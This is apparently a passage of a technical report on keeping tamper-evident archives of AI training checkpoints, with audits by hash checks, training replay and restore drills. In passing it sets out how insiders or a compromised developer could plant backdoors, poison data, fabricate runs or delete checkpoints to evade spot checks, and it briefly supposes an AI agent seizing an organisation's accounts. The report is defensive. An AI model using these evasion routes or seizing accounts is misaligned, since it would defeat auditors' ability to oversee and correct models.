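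Neither rate matters much for 200 checkpoints. The limit is the processor's hashing speed, since at 21 to 24 MB/s it would need about four years to hash the whole archive. Those speeds are from 2000s hardware, and a modern device should be faster. The processor could also sign the roots that the training machines have already computed and check the files more slowly afterwards, much as Sion proposes for busy periods.

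**HardLog** protects a computer's activity log. Banerjee and Aarne include tamper-proof logging among the protections that AI infrastructure needs, and *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) explains why it is difficult. An attacker who gains full control of a machine can erase the entries that show how they got in. Making the machine wait while each entry is sent somewhere safe would slow it too much, but sending entries in batches gives the attacker time to delete them before they are sent.

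HardLog treats 11 system calls as critical, including those that start programs or change permissions. The machine cannot carry out any of these calls until a separate device has received every earlier log entry. Entries for less dangerous events reach the device within 15 milliseconds. The average slowdown was 6.3%, and the parts for the prototype cost $120.

An attacker who gained control through one of the less dangerous events could still erase his last traces if he acted within those 15 milliseconds. The remote administrator can also tell the device to delete old logs, which is a more serious limitation for a checkpoint archive. That ability makes sense when the administrator is the defender, but here he may be the insider. Ahmad and colleagues released the prototype's code, but the repository has been read-only since August 2025, so a developer would have to maintain its own version.

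The **Reverse File System** makes a single-board computer, such as a Raspberry Pi, look like an ordinary USB disk, so the host computer can write to it as usual. The device uses the incoming disk blocks to determine what the host is doing to a protected file. It copies data added at the end of the file into a private log and ignores attempts to change the rest. The basic version costs about €100.

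Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues compare the result to an old continuous printer. An attacker can print nonsense or stop the printer, but cannot erase what has already been printed. If he breaks into the device, he may be able to change the log, but authentication codes on the entries will reveal the change. When the device detects an attempt to alter the log, it can also seal the real log and let the attacker edit a decoy. An auditor can later compare the two to see what he wanted to hide.

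The device usually waits about a second before copying new data, because the host may write blocks out of order. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues concede that this gives no strong guarantee, although it never failed in their tests. A stricter mode waits for the host to confirm each write but is much slower.

HardLog and the Reverse File System are more useful for the archive's records than for the checkpoints. A log of hashes, cartridge movements and vault openings grows by a few kilobytes a day, so even the slowest device can keep up.

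### An air gap and a "logical" air gap

IBM's *Modern data protection innovations to fight cyber threats* describes tapes on a shelf and online vaults. The tapes have an air gap, but an online vault stays connected even if it has a retention lock.

Cloud companies, including AWS, also sell "logically air-gapped" vaults. These hold backups in a separate account, usually with a retention lock and sometimes with separate encryption keys. Administrators of the developer's main account can't delete the copies, and neither can someone who steals an administrator's password. But the vault is always online, so a flaw in the provider's software could expose it, and the developer still has to trust the provider's staff.

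One way to test whether a copy is air-gapped is to imagine an attacker in another country who has every password at both the developer and the storage provider. If the attacker could alter or erase the copy without anyone touching a cable, disk or cartridge, it has no air gap. A tape inside a robotic library fails this test because the robot will load it whenever the software sends the command. The tape is air-gapped only once someone moves it out of the robot's reach.

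A logically separate vault is still worth having, because staff can check it every day and restore a checkpoint from it within hours. It makes a good working archive, with the offline tapes as a fallback if an attacker compromises all connected storage.

### Making the offline copy

The machine that writes the tapes receives checkpoints from the online archive, and an attacker who controls the archive might use that connection to reach the tape drive. A one-way link, or data diode, makes this harder. It is typically an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. An attacker can still send harmful data in, so the tape-writing machine should only hash and copy the bytes, and never load a checkpoint as a model.

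A one-way link cannot carry retransmission requests from the receiver, so the sender adds redundancy, and an operator can phone to request any 1 GB block that is still missing. A 10-gigabit-per-second link carries 14 TB in 3.1 hours.

1. The archive sends the checkpoint over the one-way link, and the writing station saves it on its own disks.
2. An operator gets the root hash from the custodian by phone or on paper and compares it with the one the station computes. An error caught here costs nothing, but an error on a WORM cartridge wastes the cartridge.
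3. The station writes two cartridges. Each contains the checkpoint, its list of block hashes, the software needed to read it and the catalogue so far.
4. The operator moves each cartridge to a different drive, reads it from beginning to end and compares the root again. A misaligned drive can write tapes that no other drive can read, and one with altered firmware could report a false success.
5. Two people from different departments put each cartridge in a case with a numbered seal. They sign a log entry that gives the cartridge's serial number, the seal number, the checkpoint, its root, the date and both their names.
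6. They send the entry to the custodian before either cartridge leaves the building.
7. Two carriers take one cartridge to a vault far enough away that the same fire or flood would not destroy both. The vault keeper checks the serial and seal numbers against the custodian's list instead of the carriers' paperwork.
8. The vault has two locks, and no one person holds both keys. Someone outside the storage team reviews the log of every opening.

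The station should encrypt the tapes so that a thief can't read the model from a stolen cartridge without the keys. The keys must be kept for as long as the tapes. After the vault confirms delivery, the operator wipes the station's disks.

If an investigator needs checkpoint 120, staff should bring out only one of the two cartridges and read it on an isolated machine. The other stays sealed until the first is back in its vault and has passed another hash check.

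A checkpoint has no offline protection until this procedure is complete. If a training run produces 200 checkpoints in 54 days and the carriers travel once a week, about 26 checkpoints will accumulate between trips, with both copies of each in the same building.

### How many tapes, how long and how much

An LTO-9 cartridge holds 18 TB, and a drive writes about 400 MB per second, so one checkpoint takes

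$$\frac{14{,}000{,}000\ \text{MB}}{400\ \text{MB/s}} = 35{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 9.7\ \text{hours}.$$

All 200 take 81 drive-days. These figures assume no compression, since encrypted data cannot be compressed and weights do not compress much anyway.

LTO-10, the newest generation, went on sale in 2025. Its cartridges hold 30 TB or 40 TB, but the drives still write at about 400 MB per second, so upgrading saves shelf space but doesn't make writing faster.

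| | LTO-9, 18 TB | LTO-10, 30 TB | LTO-10, 40 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridges for 2.8 PB, filled completely | 156 | 94 | 70 |
| Cartridges if no checkpoint is split | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Time to write one checkpoint | 9.7 hours | 9.7 hours | 9.7 hours |
| Time to write all 200 on one drive | 81 days | 81 days | 81 days |
| Media for one unsplit copy, at $10 per TB | $36,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |

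The price of $10 per TB is a round planning figure, not a quotation. Filling every cartridge saves money but splits some checkpoints across two tapes, and losing either tape would make the checkpoint unusable. Keeping each checkpoint on one tape is worth the extra few thousand dollars. The 30 TB cartridge suits this run best because it holds two 14 TB checkpoints with little waste, and the 40 TB cartridge also holds only two.

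The developer should check that WORM cartridges are available in the capacity it wants. IBM's *WORM functionality for LTO tape drives and media* says that all its LTO drives after the third generation support WORM, which includes LTO-10. But a drive can't turn an ordinary cartridge into a WORM one, and manufacturers may not offer every capacity in both forms. If the supplier can't deliver LTO-10 WORM cartridges before the run starts, LTO-9 is a reasonable choice.

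Reading every tape back doubles the drive time to 162 days per copy, or 324 days for two copies, which would keep six drives busy throughout a 54-day run. Eight drives would allow for breakdowns and busy periods, such as reinforcement learning, when 20 checkpoints might arrive in a day or two. The eight drives would clear that backlog in about four days.

Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues give the price of an LTO-8 drive as about €4,000, so eight would cost about €32,000, though newer drives may well cost more. Media for two copies on 30 TB cartridges would cost about $60,000. Staff, vault space and transport could easily cost more than the equipment over ten years, but the total would be very small next to the cost of training a trillion-parameter model.

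### How offline copies fail

Offline copies usually fail because nobody checks them. Operators can monitor an online archive every hour from a dashboard, but they have to read a tape to know whether its data is good. If a bad cable caused the station to write blank data for three weeks, and the operators skipped the read-back, the developer might find out only during an investigation. Counting the cartridges would not reveal the problem, since they would all be on the shelf with their seals intact. One drive can read a full copy in 81 days, so a developer has time to read every tape each year.

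**Media decay** is more gradual. Tape makers often quote a life of around 30 years in a cool, dry room, but a hot warehouse can shorten that considerably. Drives correct small errors during reads and count the corrections, so staff can notice a rising count before any data is lost. If a block fails, they can restore it from the cartridge that holds the second copy.

An insider may try to pass off sabotage as tape decay. Decay tends to affect scattered blocks, often on several tapes from the same batch or shelf. If only checkpoints 118 to 125 are unreadable while neighbouring cartridges are fully readable, staff should suspect sabotage.

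Drives usually become obsolete before tapes wear out. LTO-9 drives can read LTO-8 tapes, but LTO-10 drives cannot read LTO-9 tapes, so replacing old drives with new ones may make a whole vault unreadable. Nothing looks wrong until the last old drive breaks. The developer should keep at least two working drives of the right generation, along with a computer that can run them, and use both every year. If only one still works, the developer should copy the archive.

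The lock on checkpoint 120 lasts at least until the end of 2036, and could last into the 2040s if the model stays in use. The developer should expect to move the archive to new media at least once in that time. With eight drives working in pairs, copying 2.8 PB takes about 20 days, and reading the new tapes back takes another 10.

Media renewal also gives an insider a good opportunity to tamper, because every checkpoint passes through the copying station and staff expect old tapes to leave the vault. The insider could write a doctored checkpoint to the new tape and send the genuine one for destruction. Staff should check each new tape against the root that the custodian received during training, not just against the old tape, which the insider may already have swapped. They should keep the old tapes until someone outside the storage team has confirmed the results, and then shred them with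 two people present.

In Sion's design, the storage operator cannot authorise a migration alone. An outside authority signs a certificate naming the old secure processor and its replacement, and the old processor transfers its records only after checking the certificate and the new processor's identity. A tape vault can apply the same idea without special hardware by requiring the custodian to approve a list of old and new cartridge numbers before migration begins.

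The person who carries the tapes may be the insider. If he loses a cartridge, the vault keeper notices on the day it should have arrived. If he swaps one, a mismatched serial or seal number may reveal the swap, but he could forge both. A hash check on arrival would catch it, but this requires a drive at the second site and takes 9.7 hours per checkpoint. If he copies a tape and delivers the original, the only sign may be a trip that took longer than usual, which is another reason to encrypt the tapes.

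Requiring two carriers makes all of this harder, but two people can collude. The developer should vary the pairs and give carriers no access to the copies that stay at the first site. A corrupt pair could then destroy or replace the copy of checkpoint 120 they were carrying, but an investigator could still check the copy at the first site and compare any replacement with it.

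## Auditing the archive and the training run behind it

An archive is useful as evidence only if someone outside the storage team checks it regularly. For the 200 checkpoints in the running example, an auditor needs to determine whether every promised checkpoint is there, whether each one matches the hash the custodian received, and whether each one came from the training run the developer describes.

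Passing one of these checks is weak evidence of passing the others. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues against merging such checks into a single audit score. An intact hash chain shows that nobody has altered a record since it was added to the chain, and a successful re-run shows that the recorded interactions are reproducible, but neither shows that the claimed training produced the record.

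### Finding missing and mismatched files

To find missing checkpoints, the auditor compares three lists: the checkpoints the developer's rule requires, the hashes the custodian holds, and the files now in the archive. If the rule requires a checkpoint but the custodian has no hash for it, either the training system never saved it or somebody withheld it. If the custodian has a hash but the archive has no matching file, the file existed and someone has since lost, hidden or deleted it. A file without a hash entered the archive outside the normal procedure, and nobody can say how old it is.

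The auditor then hashes every file and compares the results with the custodian's hashes. Reading 2.8 PB takes about a week, so the auditor may be tempted to check only a sample.

### When a random sample is enough

Suppose that a fraction $s$ of the records is bad and the auditor makes $k$ independent random draws. Each draw misses the bad records with probability $1-s$, so the chance of finding at least one is

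$$P = 1-(1-s)^k.$$

If a tenth of the records are bad, checking 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. That number doesn't depend on the size of the archive, which makes sampling attractive for very large archives.

But an insider with one thing to hide may need to alter only one checkpoint. Then $s$ is 1/200 and the formula gives 598 draws, about three times the number of checkpoints, because independent draws can land on the same checkpoint twice. An auditor who never repeats a checkpoint has a $k/200$ chance of finding the altered one in $k$ draws, but must still examine 190 of the 200 checkpoints for a 95% chance.

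| Altered checkpoints, out of 200 | Chance that 10 draws find one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 190 |
| 5 | 23% | 90 |
| 10 | 41% | 51 |
| 20 | 66% | 27 |

These figures are for draws without repeats. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report the same chances for *ReplayAudit*, a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, with ten draws from 200 training steps of which one, five or ten are bad.

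The auditor should therefore check every hash. Sampling is for checks that are impractical to run on every file, and for faults likely to affect many files at once. It also works as a quick test between full checks. For example, the archive could read one random 1 GB block from each checkpoint, which takes 40 seconds in total at 5 GB per second, and verify it with a Merkle proof. This would expose any checkpoint that somebody had swapped for another, because nearly every block would differ, but it would have only a 1 in 14,000 chance of catching an edit to a single block.

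### Replaying a stretch of training

The auditor needs to replay training to test whether a checkpoint was genuine when the training system submitted it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs, explains that an outsider can't repeat the whole run because doing so would cost as much as the original, and the developer would probably refuse to reveal its data, weights and settings.

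Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, described a cheaper method. They were thinking partly of ownership disputes, in which a company has to prove that it trained a model it says someone stole. During training, the company saves the weights every $k$ steps. For every step it also logs which data it used, a hash of that data, and the settings. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps and arrives at its own version of the next set, $W'_{t+k}$. The segment passes if the two versions are close enough:

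$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta,$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\delta$ is a tolerance fixed beforehand.

The verifier also checks the starting point. If the company says it began with random weights, a statistical test can show whether the starting weights fit the distribution it claims. If it began with an existing model, the company needs a proof for that model too. Without this check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim to have started from very lucky random weights. In the running example, the archive includes the untrained model from step 0, so an auditor can run the same test.

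Jia and colleagues save effort by replaying only the largest weight changes from each pass through the data. They expected a forger's shortcuts to leave large jumps, since honest updates tend to be small. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) report in *SciCheck* that other researchers later showed an adversary can construct logs that pass the check with less work than honest training takes.

Xia and colleagues change the method by restoring the complete training state instead of the weights alone, and by requiring an exact match instead of a tolerance, which a cheat could exploit by making many small changes. The auditor also waits until the trainer has committed to every record, then picks the steps to check using randomness the trainer could not have predicted.

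#### Choosing where to look

Auditing the steps where training behaved oddly can miss tampering. Xia and colleagues ranked the steps of real fine-tuning runs by the change in error and the size of the weight update, then drew most of their sample from the top 15%. In 200-step runs with five tampered steps, the top 15% included three of them when the tampering was a quadrupled learning rate. When the tampering was a skipped update, the top 15% included one tampered step in one run and none in the other two.

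On a smaller model, this kind of sampling cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate cases, compared with uniform random sampling. In a skipped-update case, the audit took 38% longer. Even the savings are optimistic, because Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes using knowledge of where the bad steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't have. An insider who knew the ranking rule could also try to make the tampered steps look ordinary, so at least part of the sample should be uniformly random.

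#### What a replay costs in the running example

The main pretraining checkpoints are 2,000 steps apart. If the 231,000 steps take 54 days, replaying one interval on the original cluster takes about 11 hours, and replaying ten takes nearly five days. Few developers would give up a whole cluster for that long without a specific suspicion.

Random replays take much less compute if the custodian uses its 20 random picks as ten pairs of neighbouring crash-recovery saves. The saves in each pair are 9.3 minutes apart, or about 28 steps, so replaying all ten pairs takes about an hour and a half. The custodian should request a pair only after receiving both hashes, because requesting the earlier checkpoint first would reveal that the next 28 steps had to be run honestly.

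Ten pairs cover about 0.1% of the run. If somebody had fabricated a tenth of the run, checking ten pairs would expose the fraud about 65% of the time. It would almost certainly miss a single short stretch of tampering, which may be enough to plant a backdoor. Replaying later stretches would not help either, because, as Xia and colleagues point out, once somebody has altered the model, every later step can be computed correctly from the altered state.

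Replay is more useful when an investigator already has a suspect interval. If tests show that the model's behaviour changed between checkpoints 120 and 121, an 11-hour replay of that interval is easy to justify. If the replay doesn't reproduce checkpoint 121, something happened that the records leave out. If it does, the cause is probably in the recorded data, code or settings, which the investigator can search.

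A successful replay doesn't show that the training data is clean. If an engineer slips poisoned documents into the recorded batches, the replay will still match perfectly, and Xia and colleagues exclude this attack from those their system can detect. But to pass the replay, the attacker has to leave the poisoned documents in the archive.

### Why two honest replays can differ

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. A machine that keeps four significant digits and starts from 1,000 will still have 1,000 after adding 0.4 twice. If it adds the two 0.4s together first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,001. Graphics processors split sums into many parts and may combine them in a different order each time. The differences are tiny at first, but training can magnify them over many steps.

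One answer is to allow some difference between the replayed and recorded weights. Nguyen and colleagues measure the error by dividing this difference by the distance the weights moved during the segment. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and a forger who submits the same weights for the start and end of a segment gets an error of 1. They set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest run, subject to a small minimum. For an image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one test, a segment with only 35 genuine steps out of 50 passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

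The alternative is to force the processors to add in a fixed order. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. Recording a 7-billion-parameter run this way made training 13% to 50% slower, with larger slowdowns for longer passages of text. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report a slowdown of only 1.6% to 8.2% for a model of the same size on eight processors, so the slowdown depends heavily on the set-up. They also report that when engineers split individual layers across processors, as they often do for very large models, the available deterministic settings cut communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

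Exact replay also requires the same type of processor and the same software, so an investigator in 2036 might need several hundred processors bought in 2027. Xia and colleagues cite a recent system that reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA processors exactly on an ordinary CPU, but the system would probably be too slow for a trillion-parameter model.

The developer should run the random replays during training or soon afterwards, while it still has the cluster. If it can't make training deterministic, it should replay one short interval several times and send the custodian the differences between the results. An auditor would then know how much variation is normal for this run before anyone had a reason to argue for a generous tolerance.

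### Keeping only the segments that get checked

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck so that one scientist can verify another's training run. The trainer saves checkpoints throughout the run and, after each pass through the data, commits that pass's checkpoints to a public ledger as one Merkle root. The verifier then picks random segments to replay, and the trainer deletes all checkpoints except those for the chosen segments. The verifier also trains a reference model and tests whether the trainer's gradients have similar statistics to the reference model's.

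Experiments on the method used 2,700 training runs of three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The simulated cheats flipped the signs of some gradient values, corrupted part of the training data, or fabricated part of the run. The F1 score measures detection, and is 1 if a test catches every cheat and rejects no honest run. Rejecting every run would score 0.40.

| Network | F1 score | Honest runs rejected |
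|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 0.966 | 0% |
| Image classifier | 0.906 | 4.4% |
| Autoencoder (compresses and rebuilds images) | 0.976 | 0% |

All of the missed cheats were fabricated runs. With ten segments replayed, 31% to 47% of these runs passed when a tenth of the training was fake, 2% to 4% passed when three tenths was fake, and none passed when half was. The sampling formula predicts at most 35%, 3% and 0.1%, so the results fit it fairly well. Every run with flipped gradients or corrupted data failed, but this was an easier test because those cheats affected the whole run and any replayed segment would reveal them.

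The method detected fabricated runs almost entirely through replay. The gradient statistics could not distinguish a fabricated run from an honest one, because the forger had copied genuine statistics and added a little noise. The replays took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the reference model raised the total compute for verification to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of retraining. No auditor will train a second trillion-parameter model for comparison, so only the replay half of the method is useful for a frontier run.

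If the verifier announces the draws one pass at a time, the trainer will know when all ten have been made and can then fabricate the remaining segments without being caught. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the trainer can't use earlier draws to predict later ones. They also point out that a trainer could submit honest segments from one run and the finished model from another. The verifier can catch this by using hashes to check that each segment ends where the next begins and that the last one ends at the submitted model.

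#### What the deleted checkpoints would have been worth

Deleting the checkpoints that were not randomly selected reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. That is reasonable if the audit only has to decide whether to accept the run now, but a later investigator would have only the selected segments. If someone discovered a backdoor two years later, the checkpoints on either side of its first appearance would probably be gone, leaving only their hashes.

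An insider who planted a backdoor in one segment would also most likely escape detection at the time. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the spot-check would find a single tampered segment in only 1.5% to 12% of their runs. After the check passed, the trainer would routinely delete the evidence.

In the running example, the saving isn't worth it, because tape for a full copy costs only about $30,000. The method might also save less than it did in these tests. The small networks passed through their data 25 times, but a large language model may pass through most of its training text only once, so the developer would need another rule for when to delete.

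### Checking updates while training runs

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to check updates by replaying them during the run instead of afterwards. A program running beside the training software records fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after each update, along with a hash of the data. The program randomly selects about 1% of updates to repeat as a check, and it makes each selection only after recording the update. Each record links to the one before, and an outsider can verify the finished chain on a single processor core.

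Hashing all the weights at every update would be slow, so the program first multiplies each block of weights by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the smaller result. An attacker can still change weights without changing the hash, but only by altering many of them at once, which is harder to do unnoticed.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. In their main tests on two processors, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. A 19% slowdown would add about ten days to a 54-day run. The system almost always detected changes to the training data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

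Those changes were spread evenly through the run, which makes them easier to catch. If 1% of updates are checked, the chance of checking at least one dishonest update is about 1% when there is only one and 95% when there are 299. If an insider added 250 malicious documents, one per update, the checks would catch at least one about 92% of the time. Putting all 250 into one large batch would cut that to 1%, though a backdoor taught in a single step may not survive the rest of training.

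The scheme depends on the checking program, which runs on the trainer's machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't imitate it, extract it or modify it without breaking the record. That may be enough for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, one of their intended uses. The assumption is harder to justify for an insider with administrator rights and months to study the program, or for a developer that wants to deceive its auditors. If it holds, the program's certificate can show that an archived checkpoint belongs to the recorded run.

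#### The distance to frontier scale

| | SciCheck | Training Witnesses | ReplayAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 500,000 parameters | 2.02 billion | 14 billion, training only a small add-on |
| The running example is larger by | 2 million times | About 500 times | About 70 times |
| What it replays | Ten segments of 50 steps | About 1% of updates, during training | Steps chosen after the run |
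| Chance of catching one isolated bad update or segment | 1.5% to 12% | About 1% | 5%, for 10 random draws from 200 steps |

Frontier training runs differ from the tested ones in more than parameter count. They involve thousands of processors, frequent crashes, and reinforcement learning in which separate programs generate the training data. None of the three systems has been shown to handle these conditions. Liu and Sharma say theirs is usable now at academic and open-weight scales, which seems fair for models of the size they tested. A frontier developer could borrow the general method but would have to build and test its own software.

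### Proving the training without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. In principle, a developer could use one to show that checkpoint 120 led to checkpoint 121 while keeping both secret, but existing systems are far too slow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion parameters, and they cite an estimate that current methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

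One proposal requires proof of only a random sample of the calculation. The developer commits to hashes of intermediate results during training, and devices on the network record hashes of the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks entries at random, and the developer proves that those entries are correct. Sampling works very well here because one step produces so many numbers. If an error affects at least 1% of them, the chance that 4,605 draws all miss it is at most about 1 in $10^{20}$.

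Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working demonstration is about 36 months away and that the developer's overhead would be below 10%. Nobody has built the system yet, and 13 research problems remain open. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The stages in the running example are based on Kimi K2, which uses both.

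Even this design would need an archive for the developer to test any step in the run. Proving a step requires the weights from that step, and the proposal keeps only a rolling window of recent weights. The developer would have to keep the weights from every step or replay training from stored checkpoints.

### What auditors need to see

The checks need very different levels of access. To look for missing files, an auditor needs the developer's rule, the custodian's hashes and a full listing of the archive, none of which reveals anything about the weights. Hashing the files requires reading every byte, but the bytes can stay encrypted if the custodian also holds a root hash of the encrypted copy. When the archive makes that copy, someone must confirm once that it decrypts to the original checkpoint.

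A replay exposes the full checkpoint, the code, the settings and some of the training data to the auditor. To limit how much data the auditor sees, Jia and colleagues suggest that the developer publish hashes of its data during training and later reveal only the batches the auditor selects. Those batches must match the published hashes.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors of leading AI companies need deep access to private information, including model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This would suit a replay because the 14 TB of secret weights could stay on site.

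During an on-site audit, the developer controls the computers and could make them show a false result. The auditor should therefore bring independent hashing software, install the replay software from the archived copy, and choose the machines at random. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They say that the top two levels are not yet feasible, so a replay on the developer's own cluster is useful evidence but cannot rule out such deception.

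### The restore drill

A file can match its hash and still be useless. The key may be missing, the loading software may no longer run, or the archive may never have included part of the training state. The only way to find out is to restore a checkpoint and use it.

1. The auditor picks a checkpoint at random and asks for it without warning. Staff retrieve one copy, and the auditor times how long this takes.
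2. Staff who did not build the archive decrypt the checkpoint on an isolated cluster, following only the written instructions. The auditor checks its hash.
3. They load the weights with the archived software and repeat a few tests from the training log. The scores should agree, apart from small rounding differences.
4. They load the full training state and continue training for 20 or 30 steps with the recorded data. The error should follow the original log closely.
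5. The auditor records every missing file, forgotten password and undocumented step. The developer fixes them and repeats the drill.

The auditor should test a checkpoint by resuming training from it, because the model would run even if the archive had lost the optimizer state. The missing state may show up only as a jump in the error when training resumes. If the random-number or data-loader files are wrong, the error may look normal while the model trains on the wrong batches, so the auditor should also compare the hashes of the batches with those in the log.

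The full drill needs a lot of hardware because, at 80 GB of memory per processor, the complete state fills 175 processors and the working weights alone fill 25, before counting the memory needed for the calculation itself. A developer could test loading the weights every year and test continuing the training less often, perhaps once for each stage of the run and again before retiring any type of processor.

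Sampling suits these drills because most of the likely faults affect many checkpoints. A lost key or an obsolete file format could make all 200 unreadable, and a single drill would reveal it. Pretraining and reinforcement learning may use different software, so the auditor should test at least one checkpoint from each. The first drill should happen in the first few days of the run, when the developer can still start saving a file it forgot to include.

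### What each finding indicates

| Finding | What it probably indicates | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The rule requires a checkpoint, but the custodian has no hash | A failed save, or somebody held it back | Look for a crash at that time in the training log |
| The custodian has a hash, but the archive has no file | Loss, deletion or a hidden version | Search all versions, then retrieve the offline copy |
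| One or a few blocks have the wrong hash | A storage fault or a targeted edit | Preserve the bad file and compare it with a good copy |
| Nearly every block has the wrong hash | A different checkpoint, or further training | Compare it with neighbouring checkpoints and check who had access |
| All hashes match | The files have not changed since the custodian received the hashes | Use replay to test whether they were genuine at the start |
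| A replay differs slightly | Rounding, or a small change hidden within the tolerance | Repeat it on matching hardware and compare with the normal variation |
| A replay differs greatly | Tampering, wrong records or an incomplete training state | Check the restore first, then the data, code and settings |
| A replay matches | The recorded inputs lead to the next checkpoint | Search the data and code if the model still behaves suspiciously |
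| The hash matches, but the checkpoint won't load | A missing key, missing software or a faulty original save | Try a neighbouring checkpoint to see how far the problem extends |
| The model loads, but its test scores differ from the log | Different test software, a false log or the wrong checkpoint | Repeat the test with the archived software |
| The released model doesn't match its archived copy | A release error or a model swap | Withdraw the model until someone finds the cause |

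## When the party that keeps the archive is compromised or wants it changed

Most of the auditor's checks compare something in the archive with something the retaining authority does not control, usually the custodian's hashes. If the authority controls the hashes too, the auditor can only compare the authority's records with one another, and the authority can make them agree. An attacker or an AI agent that has taken over all of the authority's accounts can do the same, so an auditor may be unable to tell a compromised organisation from a dishonest one.

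### The argument from total control

Suppose a training run had the history $h$. An honest developer would show the auditor a set of evidence $E(h)$, made up of checkpoints, hashes, signatures, logs and a catalogue. The auditor applies some test $T$, which has to pass every honest developer:

$$T(E(h)) = \text{pass} \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ that an honest run could have.}$$

A dishonest developer invents a more flattering history $h'$ and presents the matching evidence $E(h')$. If the developer controls every item of evidence, it can fabricate the whole set and pass the test. A stricter test that rejected this evidence would also fail an honest developer whose run really did follow $h'$. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs something the developer cannot rewrite, such as a root hash that a custodian received last June.

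The argument depends on the developer being able to forge the evidence. Logs and hashes are easy to forge, since recomputing them takes seconds. Checkpoints are harder because the auditor may replay the training between them. If somebody poisoned the run just after checkpoint 120, the developer would have to retrain from that checkpoint to produce a clean version. With 200 checkpoints evenly spaced over 54 days, this would occupy the whole cluster for about three weeks.

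The forged series must also end at the model the developer released, because users may have saved that model's answers, and outsiders have exact copies if the developer published the weights. Training on clean data leads to different weights, so the forger would have to join a clean history to a poisoned final model, and a replay of the training across the join should fail.

Deleting checkpoints is much easier than fabricating them. The developer could delete checkpoints 118 to 125, edit the selection rule, the hash list and the catalogue to match, and say that it only ever kept 192 checkpoints. A replay from checkpoint 117 to 126 could still succeed, and nothing in the archive would show that eight checkpoints were missing. The argument from total control is therefore stronger for deletion than for fabrication.

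Giving a custodian a 32-byte hash is a more reliable way to leave evidence than depending on traces that nobody fully controls. Former employees remember what happened, a cloud provider keeps invoices, and an engineer may have a forgotten copy on a disk. Such traces can expose a fraud, but nobody knows in advance which will survive, and a careful executive will look for them.

Keeping at least one copy, key or commitment outside the authority's control is only a minimum. A hash held outside reveals a swapped checkpoint but can't restore the original, and an encrypted copy held outside is useless if the authority destroys the only key.

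For this argument, several people also count as a single party if one of them can give orders to the rest. Under the SEC's 2022 rule, the executive who promises to hand over a broker-dealer's records may appoint up to two employees to stand in for him and three specialists to help. All five report to him directly or indirectly, so the six people who can reach the records are one party.

### Preventing a change and making it visible

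A lock prevents a change if even the retaining authority cannot make it. With a commitment, the authority can still make the change, but someone else can detect it. Detection requires a custodian to hold only 6.4 KB for the roots of all 200 checkpoints, while protecting the checkpoints themselves from the authority requires someone else to control up to 2.8 PB.

Visibility deters a dishonest authority only if somebody looks and getting caught would be worse for it than keeping the record. An executive who could face criminal charges over checkpoint 120 might prefer to admit that the company lost it. American federal courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable, but only if the party that lost it meant to deprive the other side of it, which is hard to prove when the deletion looks like routine cleanup.

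A regulator or a large customer could set a stricter rule and treat every unexplained gap in the archive as a failed audit. A developer would then gain nothing by blaming a gap on carelessness. The rule would sometimes punish a developer for a real accident, but developers can guard against accidents by keeping a second copy.

### How the protection can fail

The table lists the main ways an archive can lose its value as evidence, with the properties that each one breaks.

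| What happens | Property it breaks | Who would notice | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority rewrites both a file and its only hash | Unaltered | Nobody | A hash that a custodian received first |
| Someone closes the cloud account | Undeleted | The custodian, at the next check of random blocks | A copy outside the account |
| Someone destroys the encryption keys | Still readable | Nobody, until someone tries to decrypt a file | Restore drills, and key shares outside the authority |
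| The lock is too short, runs out or was never there | Undeleted | Anyone who compares each file's end date with the rule | An independent program that checks every lock |
| The storage system's clock is wrong | Undeleted, if a fast clock ends locks early | The custodian, by comparing times with its own receipts | A clock that no administrator can set |
| The training system never submits a checkpoint | Complete | The custodian, by counting hashes against the rule | A selection rule that the custodian holds before training starts |
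| Someone replaces a checkpoint before its hash leaves the training system | Genuine when captured | An auditor, by replay | Hashing in memory, and random requests for files |
| A government or the storage provider forces a deletion | Undeleted or still readable | The custodian, even if the order is secret | A copy elsewhere, and a record of the deletion |
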